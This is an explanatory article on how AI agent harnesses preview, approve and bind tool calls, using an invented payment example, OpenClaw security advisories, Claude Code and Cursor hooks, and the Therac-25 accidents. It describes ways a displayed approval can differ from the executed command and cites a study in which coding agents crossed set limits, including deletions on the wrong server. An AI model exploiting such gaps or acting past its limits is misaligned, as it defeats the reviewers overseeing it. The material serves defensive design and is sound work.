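# Previews of proposed AI actions: what a human reviewer sees, approves and gets

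## How an AI agent asks for approval before it acts

An AI agent is an AI model that can use software tools as well as write text. It can send an email, edit a file, cancel an order or pay a bill. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents stop and ask a person for permission before a consequential action. This person, the reviewer, decides from a preview, which is whatever they see of the action beforehand. The preview is often a single line with the name of an operation and a few values. Software produces the preview, and more software runs between the reviewer's click and the action, so the action that runs can differ from the one the reviewer had in mind without any error appearing.

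### The model, the tool call and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs (arguments) it takes. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run one named function with given arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to a function named `get_weather` with "Paris" as the location. The call has no effect until the developer's code reads it and runs the function. The code then sends the result back to the model, which either writes an answer or makes further calls. The arguments arrive as a string of JSON, a text format for labelled values. This string, exactly as the model wrote it, is the raw model output.

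The harness is the ordinary software around the model that receives its tool calls, asks for approval and runs them. Cloudflare, a web-infrastructure company that hosts agents, lists approval flows among the things a harness usually handles. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing "an agent" always means testing the harness and the model together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with either a tool call or a message for the user. If it responds with a call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops making calls, and a single request can lead to hundreds of them. One call in Bolin's example uses the shell, the program that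 runs typed commands, to print the contents of a file. The same tool could delete the file if given a different command, so a reviewer can learn very little from a tool's name about what a call will do.

Codex also gives the model written instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command. The model can fail to follow them, so the harness has to enforce any pause that must hold regardless of what the model writes.

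A harness's developer decides whether it asks for approval. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, has recommended since November 2024 that applications ask users to confirm sensitive operations. It also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the application sends them, to guard against malicious or accidental data leaks. Under the March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), there should always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires a server to validate the inputs it gets, but only recommends that the application show them to the user.

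### Pausing and resuming a run

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a kit for building agents that can inspect files, run commands and edit code, according to OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the developer first marks which tools need approval, either always or under a rule based on the arguments. In the sample code, cancelling an order always needs approval, and sending an email needs it only if the subject line contains the word "spam".

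When the model calls such a tool, the SDK applies the rule just before running the call. If the rule requires approval and nobody has decided yet, the SDK records a pending item instead. At the end of the turn, it pauses the run and returns the run's state and all the pending items, which are called "interruptions". The application shows each item to a reviewer and records the approval or rejection in that state. It then passes the state back, and the SDK continues from where it stopped. After a rejection, the model receives a refusal text, which the application can customize for that call.

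According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a resumed run is the same run, even if the reviewer answers much later. The application can save the state as text in a database and shut the server down in the meantime. For long waits, OpenAI recommends that developers who change their agents keep two versions of the SDK installed side by side, so that an old request resumes under the code that produced it.

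The SDK guarantees the pause but leaves the preview to whoever writes the application. The longer sample program in OpenAI's guide asks a yes-or-no question that gives the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments as the model wrote them. A shorter sample in OpenAI's page on guardrails prints only the tool's name, without the order number, and then approves the call without asking anyone. The automatic approval is obviously a stand-in for a real question, though the same page allows "a person or policy" to decide.

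OpenAI's two guides describe approving and rejecting. Other toolkits also let the reviewer edit. In LangChain's framework, described in *Human in the loop*, a person can approve a call, change its arguments before it runs, reject it with feedback, or respond in the tool's place when the "tool" is really a question to the user. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large change may lead the model to run the tool again or do something unexpected. By default, the framework also adds a note to the result recording the reviewer's change for the model. Anthropic's guide to the Claude Agent SDK also lists approval with changes, such as cleaning up a file path. The application's code makes that change, whether or not the reviewer typed it.

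After a rejection, the agent usually proposes a new action and asks for approval again. *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, a guide from the agent-building platform Letta, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all test data from a database. The model proposes a command that would empty the whole table. The reviewer denies it and explains that only records older than 30 days should be deleted. The model then writes a new command with that condition, and the harness pauses again for approval.

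Toolkits differ in how they resume an agent after a review. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes one pattern in which the model writes a program that calls tools, and approval restarts that program from the top. The harness replays the results of finished calls from a log, then executes the approved one. In LangChain, developers can make approval conditional, but the harness checks the condition again when it resumes. If the condition no longer requires a review, the harness ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool. LangChain warns that this happens even after a rejection.

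Many tool calls never reach a person for approval. An allow rule is a standing permission that lets matching actions run without a new request. The permission flow that Anthropic describes checks these rules before it calls the function that asks the user, and the user can create a rule when asked by choosing to approve and remember. In the Agents SDK, a reviewer can approve a tool for the rest of the run, including later calls with different arguments. OpenAI notes that when an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, one approval can also cover a sequence of actions, such as a move and a click.

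### From output to effect

An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. On Friday 4 December 2026 a user tells an assistant, "Pay Sam the 1.500 we owe him next Friday." Before any money can move, software has to turn "Sam", "1.500" and "next Friday" into an account, an amount and a date. The user then has to see enough of the result to judge it. Between the model's first output and the money leaving the account there are seven stages:

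1. Model output: the model writes a tool call with its arguments.
2. Normalised value: the harness parses the arguments, fills in defaults, looks things up and rewrites what it has into the form the tool will use.
3. Display: the interface turns some version of the action into a preview.
4. Reading: the reviewer looks at the preview, closely or otherwise.
5. Decision: the reviewer approves, edits or rejects.
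6. Execution: the harness runs the call.
7. Effect: something changes, such as a bank balance or the contents of a database.

Real systems don't always follow this order. The sample prompt in the Agents SDK takes its text from the first stage, so any changes the tool's code makes to the arguments come after the reviewer has answered. The last two stages are also easy to confuse, because the agent usually ends by reporting that the job is done. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

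What the reviewer saw can differ from what the harness executed at six points in this chain. During processing, code may change or add values after the model has written its call. OpenAI advises developers to let code supply what it already knows, so a refund call can leave the model without an order number. Drift is a change in the action or its surroundings between approval and execution, and much can change in Cloudflare's longest-running pattern, where a request can wait for months. The display may cut, hide or misprint a value. In Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims, the headline amount is a placeholder, and a developer who copied it unchanged would show reviewers $0 above a line with the real figure. Some effects stay unseen even when the display is accurate. In Letta's example, a reviewer who approves the original command learns only afterwards that it deleted 1,234 records.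 Summarising, by the model or by fixed code, replaces the action with a shorter description, and the reviewer cannot tell from the description alone what it omits. The last point is inattention, when a reviewer approves a correct and complete preview without reading it.

### What a "yes" is an answer to

Most approval prompts have one button for yes. A reviewer who presses it may mean that the action is what they asked for, that it is safe, or that they accept responsibility for it. Cloudflare's reasons for putting a human in the loop are similarly mixed: meeting legal requirements, overseeing high-stakes operations, catching the AI's errors, and giving users confidence.

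An action can match a request and still do damage. The command that empties the table of test data is exactly what Letta's user asked for, but whether it is safe depends on who else still needs the data and whether a backup exists. An action may also be harmless but not what anybody wanted, such as an email to the wrong colleague. Anthropic reports that Descript, a company whose agent edits video, tests for these problems separately, with criteria that include "don't break things" and "do what I asked".

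The two questions also call for different knowledge. The person who made the request is the best judge of whether an action fits it, if they can understand the preview. Judging safety may require someone who can read a database command or who knows the organisation's rules, and code can do part of the checking. For authorised security testing, OpenAI tells developers to compare each call's target, action, arguments, identity and timing with the written scope of the engagement. Ambiguous or high-risk calls then go to a human, and the harness should block the action if the review times out.

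A reviewer who approves an action may become responsible for its result, and inspecting the action can't settle who is responsible. Approval records tend to be designed with the reviewer's responsibility in mind. The sample audit table in Cloudflare's guide stores the decision, who made it, when, and optionally why, but has no column for the preview. Someone who consults the table after a loss would learn who made the decision but would need another source to find out what that person saw.

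With the payment to Sam, the same user knows about the debt, has to judge whether the money is going to the right place, and bears the loss if it isn't. An accountant approving the payment on the user's behalf could check the account details and take responsibility for the transfer, but would have to ask the user whether anyone owed Sam money.

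## From the model's output to the value that will be used

The user who wants to pay Sam can't judge the payment until software has turned the model's "Sam", "1.500" and "next Friday" into values that the payment tool can use. The code that does this is called the normaliser. In most harnesses it is split between a parser and the tool's own code, and the organisation that runs the agent may have added its own scripts.

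### How the payment changes on the way

First, code parses the model's JSON into separate values. JSON uses quotation marks to tell text from numbers. If the model puts the amount in quotation marks, the harness gets the characters 1.500, just as the user typed them. Without quotation marks, the parser reads the number one and a half, which most programs will print as 1.5. That loses the trailing zeros, which might have made someone wonder about the number format. Parsers also differ in which value they keep when the same label appears twice. If the preview and the tool use different parsers, the preview could show one payee while the tool pays another.

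Type conversion turns text into a number, a date or a yes-or-no value. The text "1.500" means 1,500.00 in Germany, where a dot separates thousands, but 1.50 in the United States. Both readings fit the text, so the code relies on a setting, such as the language of the user's phone or the country of the server. Conversion can also change a value to fit a limit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model can set a time limit on a command. If that limit is above the maximum, the harness reduces it instead of rejecting it, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. Reducing a time limit does little harm, but a payment tool that reduced amounts to a daily maximum in the same way would make a partial debt payment that nobody requested.

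The harness uses defaults to fill in what the model left out. The call to pay Sam has no currency and no account to pay from, so the harness takes both from the user's settings, which specify US dollars and the firm's main account. A preview of the model's output can't show these values, because the model never wrote them. In a more extreme example from Claude Code, the model saves its plan of work to a file and then calls the tool that asks the user to approve it, usually with no arguments. The harness adds the text of the plan from the file. A preview of the raw call usually wouldn't show the plan.

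Lookups replace a name with an identifier. The user's address book lists both Sam Lindqvist, who rents the firm a parking space, and Sam Ortega, who caters its events. If a lookup for "Sam" returns the first match in alphabetical order, the payment will always go to Lindqvist. Short names for software also have to be looked up. The model in Claude Code can start a helper agent on "sonnet", which the harness resolves to a specific version of Sonnet. Anthropic notes that the helper may start on a different model from the one requested, for example if a setting restricts which models are available.

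The meaning of some values depends on context. The file name `report.txt` depends on the current folder, and "next Friday" depends on today's date, so on Friday 4 December it means 11 December. Claude Code turns the paths in its file tools into full paths before any user-installed script inspects them, so a script that protects a folder can't miss a file because the model wrote its path differently. On Windows, however, these full paths contain backslashes, so a script that looks for forward slashes never finds a match, and the call it should have blocked goes ahead.

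Differences in units or time zones can make a correct value wrong. Many programs store a date as midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. This payment's date becomes 00:00 UTC on 11 December, which is 19:00 on Thursday 10 December in New York, where the user's firm and its bank are. If the bank's software reads the date in New York time, the money leaves a day early.

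Finally, hooks are user-installed scripts that run at fixed points and can change a call before the tool receives it. A firm might use one to add an invoice number to every payment, or to remove customers' names from text sent outside the firm. In Claude Code, the arguments a hook returns replace the entire original set. A hook that returns only the field it changed therefore drops the others, so Anthropic tells developers to include the unchanged fields.

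### The raw preview and the normalised preview

| Field | Raw model output | What the tool could receive |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Payee | Sam | Sam Lindqvist or Sam Ortega |
| Amount | 1.500 | 1,500.00 or 1.50 |
| Date | next Friday | Friday 11 December or, with the time-zone error, Thursday 10 December |
| Currency | (absent) | US dollars |
| Pay from | (absent) | The firm's main account |

A prompt that prints the raw output shows "Pay Sam, 1.500, next Friday". The name, the amount and the date could each mean two things, so eight different payments would produce this same preview. The user can't tell from it which one the bank will make. The preview still looks reassuring because it repeats the user's own words.

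If the normaliser got everything wrong, a preview of the normalised value would read "Pay Sam Lindqvist $1.50 from the main account on Thursday 10 December 2026". Anyone who knows about the catering bill could see three mistakes in the preview.

The raw output is still worth keeping in a log. When a payment goes wrong, an investigator has to find out whether the model wrote the wrong name or the lookup picked the wrong person, and can't tell from the normalised value alone.

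### Compute once, display it, run it

The harness should apply the normaliser *N* to the raw model output *x* once, then display and execute the resulting value, *v* = *N*(*x*). If it displays *x* and executes *N*(*x*), or displays *N*(*x*) and executes *x*, it asks for approval of something other than what it runs. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives the rule in business terms, which is to tie the approval to the transaction as displayed and check that the executed transaction matches it.

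The word "once" is necessary because *N* depends not only on *x* but also on the address book, the number settings, the current folder, the clock and any hooks the user has installed. Suppose the request to pay Sam waits a week and the user approves it on the morning of 11 December. If the harness works out "next Friday" again at that point, it gets 18 December. The bank then schedules the payment for a different date from the one the user approved, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

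Running *N* on the finished value can be just as bad. Suppose *N* parses numbers in German format. It treats the dot in "1.500" as a thousands separator, deletes it, and writes the result in the form the bank's software uses, "1500.00". The user approves $1,500.00. If another part of the harness then runs *N* on the approved amount, *N* deletes the dot in "1500.00" and the bank pays $150,000.

So *N* must not run again after approval unless *N*(*v*) = *v*, meaning that a second run doesn't change the value. A normaliser is idempotent if *N*(*N*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*) for every input *x*. The equation *N*(*v*) = *v* must also hold under the settings in force at execution, which may have changed since approval. Values that include their own context are the most likely to meet this condition. A full path refers to the same location from any folder, and 2026-12-11 is the same date whenever the code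 reads it. An account number stays the same when another Sam is added to the address book.

A harness can test the equation before it acts by computing *N*(*v*) and comparing it with *v*, then ask for a new approval if they differ. It's simpler to build the tool to accept only finished values, such as a date instead of text describing one. Code can also store a hash (a short fingerprint) of *v* or let the approval expire, but neither helps if something normalises the value again after the check.

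Shell commands are hard to preview because the shell itself normalises them just before they run. It replaces a wildcard such as `*.log` with the names of all matching files, and a variable with its current value. It also looks up short program names in a list of folders. In Claude Code, a hook at the start of a session can write a settings file that runs before every later shell command. Anthropic's sample file switches programs into production mode and adds a folder to the list the shell searches. The same command can therefore have different effects in two sessions.

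OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands on a user's machine, has had faults of this kind. GitLab's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (2026) describes a check that could approve a command before the shell expanded it into something broader. An allow rule gave that approval, with no person involved. Vulners' *system.run approvals did not bind PATH-token executable identity, enabling post-approval executable rebind* describes a flaw in which a short program name could resolve to a different program if the lookup changed after approval.

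One remedy is to stop the shell from rewriting anything. OpenClaw's documentation lists a few text filters that may run without a new request, and OpenClaw passes their arguments as literal text, without expanding wildcards or variables. Another remedy is to look up the program's location before asking for approval and show the reviewer the result. The confirmation dialog described in *exec approvals*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, shows the command with its arguments, the working folder and the full path of the program that the name resolved to.

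Some values don't exist before execution. If the firm owed Sam euros, the bank might fix the exchange rate only when it sent the money. The preview can't show the final sum in dollars, but it can show a maximum, and the tool can refuse to go above it. The maximum is then part of *v*, and the user has approved any amount up to it.

### OpenClaw's change to the displayed command

OpenClaw's approval prompts broke the rule, and its developers changed them in March 2026. According to OSV's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a prompt could show a shortened form of a command while OpenClaw ran a longer one. ("Argv" means the list of words that make up a command.) The advisory rates the fault as high-severity and mentions no actual attack.

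The shortened form was meant to show the part most people want to read, since agents often wrap a simple command inside a longer one that starts a shell. But the outer command determines which program interprets the inner command, so a reviewer who sees only the inner command can't know what will run.

Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the exact command and kept the shortened form as extra information. The code change, OpenClaw's *fix(security): bind system.run approvals to exact argv text*, shows the exact text under the heading "Command" in the chat service Discord. The short form follows under "Shell Preview" only if it differs, so the reader can compare the two.

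Two other advisories describe breaches of the rule in which the displayed text had gone through processing that the executed command hadn't. GitLab's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026) describes a prompt that showed tidied-up text while OpenClaw executed the original. A fault on Windows, recorded by OSV (2026), let the approval text cover only part of what ran.

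OpenClaw also had the opposite problem, in which code changed the command after the reviewer had seen it. One release rewrote approved commands to make them safer, but the rewriting could change what a command did, according to GitLab's *Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift can execute unintended local scripts* (2026). A security measure that edits the command is still part of *N* and belongs before the preview. GitLab's *Shell wrapper argv could change between approval and execution* (2026), which came four months later, describes a request for which OpenClaw could approve one resolved form of a command and then build a different one to execute. The developers had fixed the display by then, but an exact display doesn't help if the software rebuilds the command afterwards.

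### Hooks in Claude Code and Cursor

A hook in Claude Code can return modified arguments together with a decision. If the decision is "ask", the prompt shows the user the modified arguments, the hook's reason for asking, and a label for where the hook came from, such as a settings file or a named plugin. Claude Code also checks its permission rules against the modified arguments. The user therefore sees the call after the hook has rewritten it, as the rule requires.

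If the decision is "allow", the modified call normally runs without a prompt, though some actions still need one. Another kind of hook runs when Claude Code is about to ask the user, and it can both answer for the user and change the arguments. Claude Code then checks the new arguments against the rules that forbid a call or require asking the user. When a hook approves a call without a prompt, the person who installed the hook has made the decision in advance, and nobody sees the particular value.

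The order is harder to keep in Anthropic's auto mode, where a classifier (an AI model that sorts calls into safe and unsafe) replaces most of the prompts. The classifier on Anthropic's server reviews the arguments that the model wrote. If a hook changes them later, the classifier hasn't reviewed the resulting call, and Claude Code can deny it with a message that "a hook changed this call's input after auto mode reviewed it".

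After such a denial, the model can resend the changed call word for word so that the server reviews the changed version. The hook runs again and can still block the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code discards any new changes the hook makes to it. According to Anthropic, the call that runs is therefore the one the server reviewed. This means the hook doesn't have to be idempotent. In the same sessions, however, certain hooks from settings files and plugins can change shell commands and file edits without triggering this denial.

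Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has similar hooks. In *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that when a hook rewrote the content of a new file, Cursor logged the rewritten content but saved the original. Someone replying for Cursor's team reproduced the fault and confirmed it. When the agent writes a file, the only change Cursor applies from a hook is to the file's location. For shell commands, it applies changes to the command, the folder and the time limit.

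In the terms of the rule, Cursor computed *v*, recorded *v* and executed *x*. If a firm relied on such a hook to strip passwords from files, its log would show them removed, but they would still be on its disks. The test hook also used the "ask" setting, which should make Cursor ask the user first, but no prompt appeared. According to the reply, Cursor accepts this setting for this type of hook but doesn't yet enforce it. An earlier thread, *Hooks*, reports the same symptom in version 2.4.21 for hooks on shell commands and outside tools. The reply there recommends blocking critical operations outright until "ask" works again.

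Cursor's team suggested two workarounds for the lost rewrite. A hook can correct the file after Cursor saves it, but the original content is then briefly on disk. Or the hook can reject the write and tell the agent to resend it with corrected content. The second option takes longer but fits the rule better, because the corrected content becomes the model's new output and goes through every step from the beginning.

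### Objections to showing the normalised value

Normalised values can be very hard to read, unlike words such as "Sam" and "next Friday". The bank's software may identify Sam Ortega only by a string of 20 digits, and it may store midnight UTC on 11 December as 1796947200, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A preview with those two values would be exact, but most people would approve it without understanding it.

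Code can solve most of this by taking each value that the tool will use and looking up the name that belongs to it. If it copies the name from the model's call instead, the preview shows "Sam" again. The label must also distinguish between the candidates, as "Sam Ortega, account ending 4471" does. The tool itself should keep using the identifier, because system identifiers stay accurate even when a display name changes. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article about a workplace assistant that requests access to data, makes this point.

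Whether the label or the exact value should come first depends on the value. OpenClaw puts the exact command on top, which makes sense because one extra word can change what a command does. For an account, the name is more useful on top, with the number beneath it, because few people can check 20 digits from memory. But labels can be wrong. If Ortega changed banks and somebody mistyped his new number, the preview will show his name above a stranger's account. Code can catch this by checking with the bank who holds the account, but not by reading only the address book.

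The more serious objection is that a normalised value can hide a wrong guess. A reviewer who sees "$1,500.00" can't tell whether the number format was specified or guessed, whereas a raw "1.500" would at least look odd to an American reader. Some guesses also happen before the normaliser runs. "Pay Sam the 1.500 we owe him next Friday" can mean that the payment should go out next Friday, or that the debt falls due next Friday and the user wants to pay it now. The model chose the first meaning when it filled in the date, and the normaliser can't detect the ambiguity because it receives only "next Friday".

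A preview can expose such a guess by showing the user's own words beside the resolved value. If "Friday 11 December 2026" appears next to the original sentence, a user who meant "now" may notice the mistake. Code has to copy the sentence from the user's message, because the model's call contains the model's interpretation of it. This works best for short requests. If an agent found the amount in an invoice an hour into a long task, the preview should quote the relevant line of the invoice instead.

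If a lookup finds one match, the harness can continue. If it finds none, the harness should stop, and if it finds several, it should ask the user to choose. With two matches for "Sam", for example, the code has no basis for choosing, but the user could choose in a second. If two dashboards fit an employee's request, Biometric Update's assistant asks her to choose one before showing her exactly what it will submit. OpenClaw is stricter with commands that run a script. If it can't identify exactly one file on the machine that the command would run, it refuses to run the command based on an approval.

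Letting the model decide when to ask would be risky. According to Playtech's Romanian news article *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a study called *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 2,208 requests about operating software systems, each missing some detail. The agents crossed at least one limit set for the test in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Some errors were valid operations on the wrong target, such as a deletion on the wrong server, and others went beyond what the request allowed. Warnings about the consequences didn't significantly reduce the agents' tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear.

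The researchers deliberately chose incomplete requests, so the percentages don't measure how often agents make mistakes in everyday work. They suggest that an agent will often pick one when two people are named Sam. A lookup in ordinary code can count the matches and stop if it finds more than one, regardless of which the model would have picked.

The options in the question should come from the same lookup, with enough detail to tell them apart. The user's answer also needs protection, because software may alter it on the way back to the model. According to Anthropic's release notes for 9 November 2026, in cloud sessions of Cowork, another of its products, a hook that runs after a tool has finished can no longer replace the user's answer to a question or the plan in the result of a plan approval, so the model now reads the originals.

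Too many questions would make the assistant useless, but most are avoidable. If the firm's accounts list one unpaid bill, for $1,500.00 to Sam Ortega, that bill indicates which payee and amount the user meant, so the harness can fill in both and cite the bill in the preview. The harness doesn't need to ask about the time zone either. No user wants a payment for 11 December to leave on the 10th, and the developer can prevent this by storing the date without a time.

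With these changes the preview reads: "Pay Sam Ortega (account ending 4471) $1,500.00 from the main account on Friday 11 December 2026, New York time. Matches his unpaid catering bill." The user's original sentence appears underneath. If the user corrects the amount by typing "1.450" into the preview, this is new raw input with the same two readings as before. The harness has to normalise it and show the result before making the payment.

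## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

The user has now seen a correct preview and approved a payment of $1,500.00 to Sam Ortega. The harness may not send it to the bank immediately, because a second person has to sign off or the server restarts. During this wait, either the action or the circumstances can change. For example, a hook could replace the account number after the user's click, which would change the action. Ortega could also close the account, in which case the action would be the same but would no longer work.

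Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks that something is true and acts on the result later, by which time it may no longer be true. For example, a program may check that a user has permission to read a file and then open the file by name. If someone swaps the file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. Testers easily miss these faults because the gap usually lasts a fraction of a second. When the check is a person's approval, the gap can last minutes or months.

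### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with either X-rays or an electron beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how it gave patients massive overdoses, including two at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler was entering an electron treatment with a dose of 180 rads. Most treatments used X-rays, so out of habit she typed "x" instead of "e". She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", so she started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one requested. She pressed the key to continue, as she usually did when the machine paused.

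Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died of complications five months after the treatment. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

The hospital's physicist worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it depended on typing speed. The software kept the mode and energy in a two-part variable. One routine used the first part to position the turntable, and another used the second part to choose the beam's operating parameters. The second routine then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. Leveson and Turner explain that it detected edits only early in that period. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray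 parameters. The screen showed the corrected letter, and the software apparently did not check that the two settings were compatible.

According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, the software displayed "verified" only to show that values set by hand on the machine matched those entered at the console. The manufacturer also let operators copy values with the return key because they had complained about slow data entry, according to the same sidebar, and this made fast edits more likely.

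An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. When new students at a training centre in Chicago made unusual edits, the only result was blown fuses. The circuits worked because they acted at the last moment and didn't depend on the faulty software.

Leveson and Turner warn that fixing particular bugs doesn't make a system safe, and they blame the bugs less than a design that relied on software for safety. Likewise, a check in an AI agent's harness can stop many wrong payments, but the user is better protected if the bank also enforces a daily limit.

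### How binding works

Binding is a technical check that only the action the reviewer approved can run under that approval. It usually compares a fingerprint of the approved action with a fingerprint of the action about to run.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so software can treat two inputs as identical if their hashes match.

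When the harness asks for approval, it should:

1. Collect the tool's name, the normalised arguments and any context that matters, such as the user's identity or the working folder.
2. Write them as one piece of text in a fixed format. This is called serialisation.
3. Hash the text.
4. Store the hash with a random identifier, an expiry time and a mark that the approval is unused.

Just before execution, it should:

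5. Serialise and hash the call that it is about to run.
6. Refuse if the new hash differs from the stored one, if the approval has expired, or if something has already used it.
7. Mark the approval as used and run the call.

The stored hash is computed from the serialised tool, normalised arguments and context. At execution, the harness serialises and hashes the tool, arguments and context it now has in the same way, and continues only if the result matches the stored hash. It has to take the normalised arguments from the call itself, because running the normaliser again could change them.

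The format has to be fixed because the same content can be written in different ways. JSON allows labels in any order and extra spaces between them, and one program may write an amount as 1500.00 while another writes 1500. Each variation changes the hash, so the harness would refuse a payment that nobody had altered.

A careless format can also cause the opposite error, in which different actions produce the same text. If the serialiser joins the last digits of an account number to the amount, account 4471 with $1500 becomes 44711500, and so does account 447 with $11500. Long account numbers should be stored as text, because many programs keep only about 16 digits of a number and would round a 20-digit one.

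For Sam's payment the serialised text could look like this, with an invented account number:

```
{"args":{"amount":"1500.00","currency":"USD","date":"2026-12-11","from":"main","payee":"83920175640028134471"},"context":{"user":"u-204"},"tool":"pay"}
```

Suppose the user approves the payment at 10:00 and the approval expires at 10:30. At 10:04 the harness is ready to send the payment. It serialises the call and gets exactly the same text, and therefore the same hash. Nothing has used the approval yet, so the harness marks it as used and sends the payment.

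Suppose that at 10:02 someone mistypes Ortega's account number while updating the address book, and a faulty part of the harness looks the number up again. The call now contains an account ending in 4417. The name, amount and date are still correct, so a log that recorded only those would look normal. But the hash is different, so the harness refuses the call and asks for a new approval. The two hashes don't show which value changed, but if the harness also kept the original text, it can show the user both account numbers.

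The single-use mark prevents a repeated call from paying Ortega twice, but only if the harness checks and sets the mark in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the call could both pass the check before either sets the mark. The Therac-25 had the same weakness, because its software tested and set shared variables in separate steps, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, another sidebar to the article.

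If the bank's confirmation never arrives, the bank may still have accepted the payment, so a retry could pay it twice. In the workplace assistant that Biometric Update describes, an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. A payment tool can prevent duplicates in the same way if it sends the approval's identifier to the bank and the bank accepts each identifier only once.

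The harness also has to protect the stored hash. Anyone can compute a hash, so an agent that can edit the stored record could replace the action and its hash together. To prevent this, the harness has to keep the record where the agent can't write to it or protect it with a secret key.

### What agent software binds

OpenClaw, the agent program whose misleading prompts appear in the previous section, ties an approval to more than the command's text. According to *exec approvals*, each approval is specific to the working folder, the exact arguments, any environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts) sent with the request and, where applicable, the program's full path. Pending requests expire after 30 minutes by default.

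Commands that run a script need a further check. If a reviewer approves `python3 cleanup.py`, an agent could then rewrite `cleanup.py` without changing the command. OpenClaw therefore tries to bind the script file as well, and denies the run if the file changes after approval. It also looks inside some common wrappers, such as `npx`, to find the file that will run.

OpenClaw ties an approval to one file at most and calls this protection "best-effort". A Python script often loads other files, and a change to one of those could alter what the script does. When OpenClaw refuses a command because it can't identify a single file, its documentation recommends using a sandbox (an isolated environment) or explicitly accepting the wider risk.

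Libraries for developers tend to tie an approval to fewer details of the action. ai-tool-guard's *Approval Workflows* describes a library that hashes the tool's name and arguments with SHA-256 and gives each request a random identifier. The hash leaves out the working folder and other context. By default a request expires after five minutes, but the library checks the time limit when the reviewer's answer arrives, so it doesn't cover any delay between approval and execution.

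The documentation states that changes to the arguments are "detectable via hash mismatch". Detecting a change requires comparing the hashes, but the documentation's six approval steps don't include recomputing the hash before the tool runs. Developers who want to fully bind an approval to its arguments would have to add that comparison.

When a reviewer edits an action, the approved action is no longer the one the model proposed. The harness must run the edited version and needs a new hash for it. ai-tool-guard merges the reviewer's changes into the original arguments. In an example from its documentation, a model tries to delete every record in a database, and the reviewer replaces the query with one that matches only test records and adds a limit of 100. The merged version runs, but the hash in the request still belongs to the original call. An investigator who relied on that hash would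 identify the wrong action.

TanStack's *Tool Approval* describes a different method, in which the edited arguments replace the originals completely. The software checks them against the tool's input rules just before the tool runs. Replacement makes it easier to see what the reviewer approved, because no value carries over unseen from the original. But if the reviewer's form leaves out a field, that field is lost, as with the Claude Code hooks that return only the field they changed.

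The input rules catch only errors of form. In TanStack's example of a money transfer, the amount must be above zero and the recipient's name can't be empty. If a reviewer meant to type 12 but typed 120, the edit would still pass both tests. The harness should therefore show the edited action again before running it, and compute the hash from what it shows.

### Recording what the approver saw

A hash of the action can later show whether the reviewer approved the payment that ran. The harness also has to record the preview, because the hash doesn't show whether the reviewer saw the account number or only the words "Pay Sam".

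*Approval cards v2* describes how Bernstein, a tool for running agents, makes sure the approved action is the one that runs. For each action that needs a decision, Bernstein shows the reviewer a "card" with the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the possible damage, instructions for undoing the action, and an expiry time. Bernstein serialises the whole card as JSON with sorted keys and no extra spaces, hashes it, and adds it to a log. The reviewer's decision must include the card's hash. If the hash doesn't match any card Bernstein issued, or the decision arrives too late, Bernstein refuses the action and logs the refusal.

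If Bernstein detects that a command can't be undone, it adds a warning to the card, and the card's hash covers the warning as well as the action. Adding or removing the warning later would change the hash, so nobody could claim that a reviewer saw a warning the original card didn't contain. Each log entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, computed with a secret key, so someone without the key can't rewrite an old entry without detection. The expiry check also uses the log, so an old "approve" button no longer works even if it is still visible in a chat window.

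A log can record a preview precisely even if the preview is poor. Bernstein's card identifies the arguments by their hash, and a reviewer can't read an account number from a hash, so they would have to rely on the agent's stated reason or find the arguments elsewhere. The log also records the text that Bernstein issued, which may be more than the reviewer saw, because a chat program could cut off part of it on a small screen.

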